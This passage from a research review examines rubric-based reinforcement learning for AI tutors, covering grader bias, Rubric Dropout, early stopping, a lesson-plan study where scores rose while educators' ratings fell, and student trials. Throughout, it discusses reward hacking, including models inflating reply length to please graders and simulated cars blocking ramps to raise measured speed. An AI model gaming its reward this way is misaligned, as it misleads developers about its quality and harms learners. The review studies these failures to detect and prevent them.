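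Ignoring disputed replies worked better. When the two graders differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale, Liu and colleagues replaced the reply's reward with the group average, which made its advantage zero. This affected about 5 per cent of replies and raised the HealthBench score to 0.347. The best setup, which used a different pair of graders and gave more weight to the more confident one, scored 0.364. But GPT-4o-mini was in that pair and also graded the HealthBench replies, so some of the gain may come from adapting to it. On a multiple-choice science test that needs no grader, training with the best combination scored only slightly higher than training with the best single grader (0.412 against 0.406).

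This method cannot catch a bias that both graders share, because they will not disagree. A preference for long replies is probably one such bias. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of its replies that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from about 4 per cent to 97 per cent. This was the grader that had stayed close to the reference panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so a grader can be fairly accurate on individual criteria and still encourage very long replies.

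With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a direct penalty for length cut the average reply from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the test score from 0.296 to 0.314, although the test put long replies at a disadvantage by cutting them off. Chang and colleagues used a turn penalty for the same purpose when PEARL's dialogues grew longer.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the model the same targets at every step. Rubric Dropout removes randomly chosen criteria from the reward each time, always keeping at least three. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A habit that satisfies one criterion the grader judges poorly earns credit only some of the time, while a reply that is better in many respects should score well on most sets of criteria.

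Yang and colleagues compared training on the full rubric with training that left out about 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Reference score for Qwen3-8B (%) | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
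| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half the criteria improved the late scores by about 2 points on medical prompts and 7 on science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Smaller models also tended to benefit, though less consistently. Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than using the full rubric, probably because the rest no longer covered enough of what makes a good reply.

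Similar criteria can weaken the method. If two criteria both reward encouragement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and left out each group together, which improved the reference scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies produced worse results than using no remedy, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the model was already exploiting.

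A tutoring rubric with eight broad dimensions has far fewer criteria that can be left out than a long list of specific ones. Some of its criteria should probably always stay. If the check on answer leakage were left out of a step, the model would not be penalized for giving away the solution at that step. Leaving out criteria also does not improve them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

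### Knowing when to stop

The same results suggest a simpler remedy, which is to stop training near the peak score. This would have helped more than continuing with half the criteria left out. On science prompts, the best version trained on the full rubric scored 67.5, while the late versions trained with Rubric Dropout averaged at most 57.4. The 67.5 is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many measurements on the same test, but the 10-point difference is too large for that to matter much.

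The training score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer can't use it to detect the peak and needs a separate grader that is never used for the reward. The reference grader that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training grader, which is too expensive for every reply but affordable for occasional checks. The checks have to continue throughout training, unlike PEARL's, which covered only the untrained and final versions.

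Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. They have the model write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then measure the probability it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging or moved apart within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. Within each run, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The check could also be an easy way to spot exploitation of a grader's errors in tutor training, but the experiments covered only single replies, and it would not detect a rubric that describes poor teaching.

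### Correcting the grader during training

A developer can pause training, collect expert judgements of the model's latest replies, correct the grader and then resume. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and research plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In place of human experts, they used Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

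They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores to find the largest improvement available. They then measured how much of that improvement cheaper methods could recover:

share recovered = improvement with the cheaper method ÷ improvement with the expert's scores throughout

Rewriting the grader's rubric from the expert's comments brought no benefit for the research plans. It recovered about 35 per cent of the improvement with about 30 times fewer expert judgements, but the uncorrected weak grader recovered 39 per cent when training stopped at its best point. The rewritten rubric did help with the stories, where it recovered up to 35 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the uncorrected grader.

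Retraining the grader on the expert's judgements worked much better. It recovered the full improvement for the research plans with 10 times fewer judgements, and about 80 per cent of it for the stories with up to 20 times fewer. The expert's written comments were essential. In the story experiments, a grader trained only on numerical scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each correction.

Ye and Benton also found the damage hard to reverse once a model had trained too long against a faulty grader. In tutoring, teachers would therefore need to check new dialogues often enough to catch the problem early. Even the lighter version of the retraining method for research plans started with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. A model can supply that many quickly. Teachers would take far longer and would probably disagree with each other more than one model's repeated judgements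 do, so the savings could be smaller with real teachers.

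## An experiment in which the score rose and teachers' ratings fell

In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained a model to write lesson plans that scored higher on their rubric, but educators rated the new plans much lower than the old ones. A program scored the plans by looking up values in fixed tables. It used no grader model that could misread a plan or favour flattering text, so a grader model's bias cannot explain why the plans got worse.

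### The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index

The researchers call their rubric the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. It is meant to measure how well a plan suits a particular learner. The tutor model reads a description of the learner, 80 to 120 words long, and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, choosing one of four options each time:

- how complex the content should be
- what kind of thinking task to set
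- how much support to give
- how the learner should engage, for example by listening or by working with others
- how to approach the subject, for example through set procedures or through investigation.

A plan therefore contains 25 choices. The model also writes a short explanation of each choice, which the index ignores.

Behind each description are five conditions that the model does not see directly: what the learner already knows, how far along they are, whether they work with guidance, with others or alone, how demanding the goal is, and what kind of subject it is. Eleven tables give each option a value from −1 to +1 under each condition. The researchers fixed the tables before they scored any plans. Two or three tables apply to each decision, and the program averages their values. For a novice who works with guidance, the support options score as follows:

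| Support | Value for guided work | Value for a novice | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive guidance | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Complementary support | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Facilitative coaching | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Support for working independently | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

The index is the plain average of the 25 decision scores.

### Why repeating one choice scores highest

Let *c* stand for the learner's conditions and *d*₁ to *d*₅ for the support chosen in the five activities. The plan's score for support is

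score = [*s*(*d*₁, *c*) + *s*(*d*₂, *c*) + … + *s*(*d*₅, *c*)] ÷ 5

where *s* is the decision score from the tables. The conditions are the same in every term. If the best option scores *s*\*, no term can exceed *s*\*, so the average cannot exceed it either. The average equals *s*\* only when every activity uses an option that scores *s*\*. Unless two options tie, that means the same option five times. The argument applies separately to the other four decisions, so the highest-scoring plan makes the same five choices in every activity.

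Good teachers usually reduce support as the learner improves. As an invented example, suppose that for a beginner, close guidance scores 0.8, two progressively lighter levels of support score 0.5 and −0.1, and no support scores −0.6.

| Activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support that fades | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.28 |
| Support that never changes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

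A score of −0.6 for no support is reasonable on a beginner's first day. By the fifth activity the learner should have progressed, but the program still looks up the value for a beginner. More accurate tables would not solve this, because they would still have a best option to repeat.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz say that repetition maximises any measure that scores decisions independently and averages them. This claim is too broad, because the derivation holds only if the learner also stays the same throughout. If the program updated the conditions after each activity, the best option could change from one activity to the next.

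### Before and after the correction

The researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial Google model, write plans for 2,000 invented learners. The plans averaged 0.29 on the index, while options chosen at random would have averaged about 0.18. They selected the 30 lowest-scoring cases for correction and kept the 8 highest-scoring plans unchanged as controls. Because outsiders cannot retrain Gemini's weights, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 589 cases, including the 30 selected for correction.

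Thirty-one educators rated the original plans from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the learner. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme on AI in education. Several weeks later they rated the same cases again, with the fine-tuned model's plans replacing the 30 low-scoring ones. They did not know about the index or which plans had changed. Each case received 6.5 ratings on average.

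| | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged controls | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Separate ratings for the five kinds of decision all fell too. Ratings for the controls were stable, so it is unlikely that the educators had become stricter.

Replacing Gemini with Qwen could also have lowered the ratings. To check this, the researchers had the untrained Qwen model write plans for the same 30 cases. It scored 0.06 on the index, almost the same as Gemini. But no educator rated these plans, and the similar score is weak evidence of how educators would have rated them, because the index was unrelated to the ratings of the original plans. Untrained Qwen's choices were also as varied as Gemini's, and its explanations referred to the learner about as often. These similarities are better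 evidence that the switch did not lower the ratings.

### What the educators may have disliked

The corrected plans repeated the same choices in all five activities. Two people coded a sample of 99 comments about the weakest aspect of a plan. They found complaints about repetition in 19 to 25 per cent of the comments on corrected plans and in at most 3 per cent of those on the originals. Educators who complained about repetition gave the corrected plans an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who did not.

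Even if every educator had rated the corrected plans at 3.2, ratings would have fallen by more than 1.2 points from the original 4.46, compared with the actual fall of 1.4. Some educators may have disliked the repetition without naming it as the weakest aspect, but the plans had another obvious fault.

The training plans took their explanations from a bank of 100 stock phrases that did not refer to any particular learner, and the fine-tuned model copied these phrases word for word in 748 of its 750 explanations. In the original plans, 21 per cent of the words in the explanations also appeared in the learner's description, compared with 3 per cent in the corrected plans. Educators judging whether a plan suited a particular learner had good reason to mark down such generic explanations.

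Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge they cannot fully separate the two causes. They suggest repeating the experiment with the corrected choices but having the model write its own explanations. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that the corrected plans were worse, but weaker evidence that repetition was the main reason.

### Optimisation or copying?

The fine-tuned model repeated its choices in every plan, including those for 200 learners it had not seen in training. The researchers describe this as a collapse to the index's optimum, but the model learned to reproduce its training plans through supervised fine-tuning, not by searching for a high score. For each of the 589 training cases, a program had picked the highest-scoring option for each decision, used it in all five activities and added stock phrases.

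Every plan the model learned from was therefore fully repetitive. By the end of training, the loss was about 0.003 per token, so the model gave each correct token a probability of about 99.7 per cent on average. An appendix to the paper calls this near-perfect fit and the collapse "two descriptions of the same outcome".

The algebra proves that the index favours repetition, and the experiment shows that a model trained to repeat will also do so for new learners. The experiment does not test whether a model rewarded with the index would become repetitive on its own. That seems plausible in reinforcement learning, since each switch to the best option would raise the reward, but nobody has measured how quickly it would happen or whether the plans would improve first.

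The fine-tuned model did not reach the optimum for new learners. It averaged 0.42, while the tables allow an average of about 0.66 if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Its choice of thinking task was especially poor. It gave all 200 learners repeated practice, and the score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, below the 0.14 expected from random choices. The model may have learned this from its training cases, which came from the groups for which Gemini had scored worst. Most of the 30 lowest-scoring cases were novices building a skill, for whom practice usually scores highest.

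The average index still rose, from 0.30 for untrained Qwen to 0.42, because the other four decisions improved. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that the tutor now gave every learner the same kind of task.

The researchers also argue that a plan can get a high score only by repeating itself. They trained four more models, each on plans with only one kind of decision corrected. On the training cases, these models scored between 0.10 and 0.25, compared with 0.19 for untrained Qwen and 0.40 for the fully corrected model. But correcting one decision in five could hardly have produced the full gain, and the published tables show that a fairly varied plan can score well. A plan that used the best option in three activities and the second-best in the other two would average about 0.55. Repetition would still score higher, so the index does wrongly favor it.

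### Changes inside the model

The researchers compared the model's weights before and after training. Between 75 and 93 per cent of the change, measured by its squared size, was in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They conclude that training changed what the model wrote much more than how it worked out what a learner needed.

This is consistent with the model having learned a few stock phrases and repeated choices. In the four models trained on more varied plans, the output layer accounted for less of the change, between 41 and 80 per cent. However, the size of a change is only a rough guide to its effect, since a small change in an early layer can affect every later one. Removing parts of the change and comparing the resulting plans would be a firmer test, which the researchers leave to later work.

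They also checked whether the learner descriptions contained the information that the index used. Gemini and Qwen identified the subject, the learning setting and the learner's prior knowledge almost perfectly, but their agreement with the correct label for the learner's stage was close to chance (kappa was 0.16 for Gemini and 0.05 for Qwen). A simple word-frequency classifier did no better, at 0.15, so the descriptions probably did not make the stage clear.

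Yet the index uses the stage to score three of the five decisions. The educators read the same descriptions, so they could not reliably take the stage into account either. This may be one reason their ratings were unrelated to the index even before training.

### A valid measure and a safe target

The paper's main conclusion is that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity", meaning that a measure can describe existing behaviour well and still be a bad target.

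Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator. With ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps did not move. On the true measure, total travel time, the result was about 25 times worse than before training.

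Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and optimising the proxy must produce a worse result on the true goal than ordinary behaviour did. Speed in the simulator meets both conditions. If the educators' ratings are the true goal, the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index meets only the second. Across the 38 original plans, its correlation with the ratings was −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the educators rated the lowest-scoring plans about as highly as the highest-scoring ones.

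The index may still have been valid. Ninety per cent of the original ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for a correlation to appear, and the educators disagreed about which plans were better. But the experiment never established that the index was valid, so it cannot show that a valid measure can fail once it becomes a target. The traffic simulator is better evidence for that claim.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz argue that their index would do well on the validity checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. The index meets some of the requirements, such as defining what it measures and scoring the components separately. But Bean and colleagues also recommend checking the quality of all test items, especially automatically generated ones. They also describe content validity, which requires a test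 to cover every important aspect of what it measures. A language model wrote the learner descriptions, which left the learning stage unclear. And although Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz define good adaptation as following a learner who changes, their index leaves this out. An ordinary validity check could therefore have found two of the problems before training.

Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the reward counts two of them, a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms overall. If it counts only the attic, the robot earns a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. The harm depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together compared with the parts the reward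 includes. In a lesson plan, the omitted part is how one activity builds on another, which is probably worth more than a slightly better choice in a single activity.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that when a model can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures, a proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale can be unhackable only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. No realistic tutoring rubric would meet this standard, so developers have to ask how far they can train on a rubric before the teaching gets worse.

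Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the trained model for behaviour that was rare before training. They make the penalty's weight proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the proxy's correlation with the true goal. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty. Untrained Qwen wrote no fully repetitive plans in 589 attempts, so such a penalty would have strongly discouraged them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their mathematics tutor with a related penalty, but its weight was only 0.001.

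### Letting the learner progress

If the fault is that the learner never changes, one repair is to let the learner progress. The researchers rescored the existing plans on the assumption that the learner moved up one stage every two activities and reached an "informed" state of knowledge by the third. With this change, the best plan was fully repetitive for only 45 of the 432 combinations of conditions.

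The corrected plans still scored higher than the originals, but their lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. With faster or slower progress, the lead ranged from −0.02 to 0.15. The new scores did not track the changes in the educators' ratings any better than the old scores had. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that adding the learner's progress to an activity-by-activity score is not enough.

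This is a fair conclusion about rescoring these plans. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the revised index, because that model would learn from different and mostly varied plans. The revised index also still didn't score the explanations, so it could not have reflected any drop in ratings that the stock phrases caused.

### Does the problem extend to whole-dialogue graders?

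The paper says that every rubric-based teaching score that its authors know of judges decisions separately and holds the learner's conditions fixed. It gives the reward used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues as an example, but their graders accept or reject a whole conversation, so there are no turn scores to average. The graders' instructions also allow the tutor to explain more when the student has not understood, so the right amount of help depends on what has already happened.

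PEARL is another counterexample, because Chang and colleagues average scores on criteria that apply to the whole dialogue, not to separate turns. A tutor that gave the same hint five times would probably lose points for adaptivity.

Some rubrics are closer to what the paper describes. For example, Yang and colleagues score one reply at a time on their benchmark for English tutors. But the tutor model sees the dialogue so far, so each reply comes in a different situation. If a pupil has written 2x + 3 = 14 and correctly answered the tutor's question about what the 2 multiplies, asking again would be a poor next reply. A grader that took the dialogue into account should score it lower, so averaging such scores over a conversation would not automatically reward repetition.

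The proof therefore does not apply to these systems. But a grader that reads whole dialogues can still miss progression if its rubric does not cover it. Neither PEARL nor the system built by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues has a separate criterion for withdrawing support as the student improves.

### Design principles for tutoring benchmarks

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz draw several recommendations from their results. Some would make a rubric easier to interpret:

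- check that the learner's description contains every condition used in scoring
- test separately whether the model recognises a condition and whether it acts on it
- report how each score compares with random choice
- have educators rate some deliberately poor examples, so that the ratings cover a wide range
- avoid grouping different levels of thinking together.

The experiment supports these recommendations, because its results were harder to interpret when it had no learning stage and the ratings were crowded near the top of the scale.

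Other recommendations for training are to score variety, progression and the gradual withdrawal of support directly, and to track some measures outside the score. In this experiment, a simple count of repeated choices revealed the collapse that the index did not detect. Another recommendation is to test adaptation by changing one fact about a learner and checking whether the tutor's decisions change. The researchers present this test as new to benchmarks, although Borchers and Shou, in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, had already proposed varying the prompt to test how well a model adapts its teaching.

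The most useful recommendation may be to publish an example of output that earns a perfect score. When scores come from fixed tables, a program can find such an example before any training, and a teacher who saw the same activity five times would spot the problem at once. With a grader model, no one can list every possible dialogue, but a developer can briefly train a tutor against the grader and have educators read the dialogues that score highest.

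## Whether students learn more

A tutor can satisfy a sound rubric and please experienced teachers without helping anyone learn, so researchers also have to test students. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their survey into five ranked levels, based on the strongest claim about learners that each study supports. The examples below involve the pupil who turned 2(x + 3) = 14 into 2x + 3 = 14.

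| Level | What the study shows | Example | Strongest evidence is at this level | This level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component works | A program detects that the pupil multiplied only the x | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is good by some standard | A teacher or grader approves of the tutor's question | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Behaviour changes during the task | The pupil corrects the line | 17 | 27 |
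| 4 | People learn | Pupils do better on a test after using the tutor | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Learning transfers or lasts | The pupil can expand 5(y − 2) a month later | 1 | 1 |

Teachers preferred PEARL to its base model in blind comparisons, but this is level 2 evidence because they judged the tutor's conduct and no human learner took part. The ladder ranks claims, not the quality of the research, so a careful study at level 2 may be better than a weak one at level 4. Of the 34 studies that reported an outcome for a learner or a task, only 10 measured learning in people. Only 15 of the 88 studies trained a model specifically to tutor.

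Such counts depend on what a survey includes. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, November 2026) has a broader scope, covering any educational use of generative AI, but accepts only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. It includes 52 such studies, up from 20 in March. In two American trials, students who had learned with AI were still ahead three days to a week later, but no study yet shows whether gains last much longer. Using AI to understand material helped more often than using it to produce work, though neither helped consistently. Students often enjoyed an AI tool more without learning more from it.

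Most of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

### LearnLM in UK classrooms

Few trials with real students have used a model trained to tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. They randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 got a live chat instead. Each time, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor checked every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

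| Correct answers after the help | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutor | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Any question left in the unit | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| First question of the next unit | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

Students clearly did better when they retried the question after either kind of chat than after the hints. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next unit is less certain, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −1.4 to +12.4. The trial switched students between human tutors and LearnLM from one session to the next, so it cannot show the effect of months with either.

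Google trained LearnLM to follow teaching instructions, using raters' preferences rather than a fixed rubric. Eedi instructed the model to write short Socratic replies that did not reveal the answer, and told it which misconception had led to the student's wrong choice, so LearnLM did not have to diagnose it. No group of students chatted with a model without this training under the same instructions and supervision. The trial is therefore good evidence that a trained model with a detailed prompt and an expert supervisor can do about as well as an expert alone, but it cannot show how much the training contributed.

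The supervisors' edits are more informative about rubrics. Supervisors sent 74 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. But 44 per cent of their edits, affecting about one draft in nine, changed the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating the student. One tutor described LearnLM asking students who had already found the answer to think further about why it was right, when they only wanted to move on. PEARL's rubric rewards that kind of question under metacognition. Because supervisors often stepped in, the results do not show how students would have fared with LearnLM's own pacing.

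Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini. Walker and colleagues describe a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone, where teachers used it in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with ordinary lessons, a large effect for so short a period. The students also worked in pairs, followed objectives set by their teachers, and took part in class discussions, so the model's training is only one possible cause among several.

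### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on Khan Academy's practice platform, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Khan Academy configured Khanmigo to give hints and ask questions, and to withhold answers. The trial therefore tests a tutoring style that many rubrics reward, but it doesn't test the effect of training a model on a rubric.

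Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

The programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could be chance. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, emphasises a higher figure of 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect on a student who took part for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low obtained it by dividing that year's effect by the participation rate of about 61 per cent,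 since many students left the remedial sessions as they improved. If those students kept some of the benefit after leaving, 0.14 is too high.

Both figures measure the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain.

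Oreopoulos and other colleagues tested the effect of the tutor itself in a companion experiment, which Walker and colleagues summarise. Nearly 7,000 students in 20 American schools practised mathematics on one platform, with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions. It did not significantly improve their overall results on a delayed test, but it did help with one practised item when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That requirement may have given them a reason to use the help properly.

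### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

The most discouraging result comes from Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026). In autumn 2025 they randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI tutor to their course websites. The courses had 2,379 students in total and ranged from mathematics to the humanities.

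In courses where the trial could compare sections, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

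Liu and colleagues randomised instructors rather than students, so a few unusually strict or generous markers could have affected these figures, especially in the smaller same-course comparison. Final grades also measure more than knowledge. If missed quizzes and discussions counted towards the grade, some of the drop could reflect work that students did not hand in rather than material they failed to learn. Instructors knew whether their class had the tutor, which may have changed how they taught or marked. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had access, would have given clearer evidence.

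The tutor was GPT-4o with access to course materials that each instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain directly or to tutor, but it was not trained on a rubric. In about 74 per cent of requests, students wanted information, explanations or solutions. Another 11 per cent were for practice and test preparation, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial provides little evidence about whether rubric training works, but it shows that students may use an AI tutor in place of other course activities. Training on dialogues cannot detect this substitution, because it happens outside the dialogue.

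### Hints or answers

Most tutoring rubrics assume that a hint is better than an answer, at least early on. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best support for this. In the trial, about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, another used a version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints without the answer, and a third had no AI.

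KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17 per cent lower on a test taken without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, and Oreopoulos and Low note that this version avoided the harm on the exam. But their exam scores did not show a comparable gain. Practice scores, like a simulated student's solve rate, can rise without a matching rise in learning.

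The tutor in the Türkiye trial was instructed to give hints rather than trained to do so with a rubric. The trial therefore supports rewarding a tutor for withholding answers, but it doesn't show that rewards work better than instructions.

A trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) provides contrary evidence. According to Walker and colleagues, 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5 in one of two forms. One group got the answer and an explanation immediately, while the other got encouragement, prompts and hints before the answer. The first group scored higher on the test afterwards, although the second felt more encouraged and independent and reported more mental effort. A grader with a typical tutoring rubric would probably have rated the hints higher. If so, it could have applied the rubric perfectly and still chosen the version from which students learned less.

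Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also found that students can do worse when help is held back. They had 334 university students prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first.

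These results may be compatible. Students in Türkiye were practising problems over several sessions and could copy the solutions. In the other two trials, students were learning new material for a test soon afterwards. A clear explanation may be more useful in that situation than struggling alone. The students also differed in age and motivation. A rubric could allow for such differences by specifying when a tutor should explain, as PEARL's does, but these trials do not show how long a tutor should wait before explaining.

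Records of ordinary use do not settle the matter either. The plain assistant in the study by Lee and colleagues had no instructions to teach, and 203 students used it on a university AI course. Lee and colleagues used a model to classify each reply by how much of the task it did for the student:

| Level of help | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gives a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explains an approach the student must still apply | 40.3% |
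| Hints at a relevant idea or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Asks the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gives no real help | 2.2% |

Students' next messages varied with the level of help they had just received. After an explanation, they most often asked a conceptual question. After a complete solution, they most often asked the assistant to write something else. Earlier results and the kinds of message students sent explained 12 to 30 per cent of the variation in scores on three exams taken without AI. Adding the average level of help each student had received explained only another 1 or 2 per cent, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

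Hints and solutions may still differ in how well they teach. So few replies were hints that almost no students received enough of them for a comparison. The classifier also matched people's labels only 75 per cent of the time and often mistook solutions for explanations. Students who ask for complete solutions may also differ from those who ask for explanations in ways that affect their exam results. To separate the effect of the help from these differences, a trial would have to assign the level of help at random.

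### Training a system to choose the next problem

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the sequence of practice problems, not to train the tutor's conversation. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, they gave 770 high school students in Taiwan the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month Python course. One group worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other group, a system chose the sequence using signals about their learning that a language model had extracted from their behaviour.

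Walker and colleagues report that students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken without AI. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained the most. Students with and without the adaptive sequence had the same tutor, so its dialogue style is unlikely to explain the gain unless the choice of problems changed how students talked to it. Greater engagement may explain the gain, as the adaptive group did not simply do more problems or harder ones.

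A system that chooses problems has an easier task than a tutor trained with a rubric. It picks from a limited set of actions, and students' behaviour on the next problems gives some information about whether it chose well. A rubric reward scores open-ended text that may be good or bad in many ways, often with only a simulated student's response. The signals used to choose problems are still proxies, and a system could presumably learn to exploit them too. But this trial tested students with an unassisted exam at the end of a real course, and none of the rubric-trained tutors has been evaluated in a comparable trial.

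The result also suggests that some of what helps students is not in the tutor's replies. A tutor trained on conversations that each cover one given problem never learns to decide when a student needs an easier problem or has practised enough. In a longer course, those decisions might matter more than the wording of a hint.

### When students don't use the tutor

A rubric for tutoring replies can score only the conversations that take place. In the Tennessee trial, 96 per cent of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but most used it little. In second-year records for 563 students, the median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, so Khanmigo usually had no chance to diagnose the error.

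Students' messages were also unlike the replies of a cooperative simulated student:

| Message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject | 9.3% |

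The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making no effort, or may be answering the question, since a Socratic tutor asks for this kind of reply. Other messages are clearer. When Khanmigo asked one student what they noticed about a rectangle, the student told it to just give them the answer because they had already got it wrong. When students did use Khanmigo after a mistake, the median conversation contained only three of their messages. Chang and colleagues' trained tutor averaged about seven exchanges with its simulated students, so a real student might leave before a tutor using a similar strategy had finished.

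Low use can cancel out better teaching. As a rough calculation, the benefit of a tutor across all of a student's mistakes is

total benefit = share of mistakes that lead to tutoring × average benefit when they do

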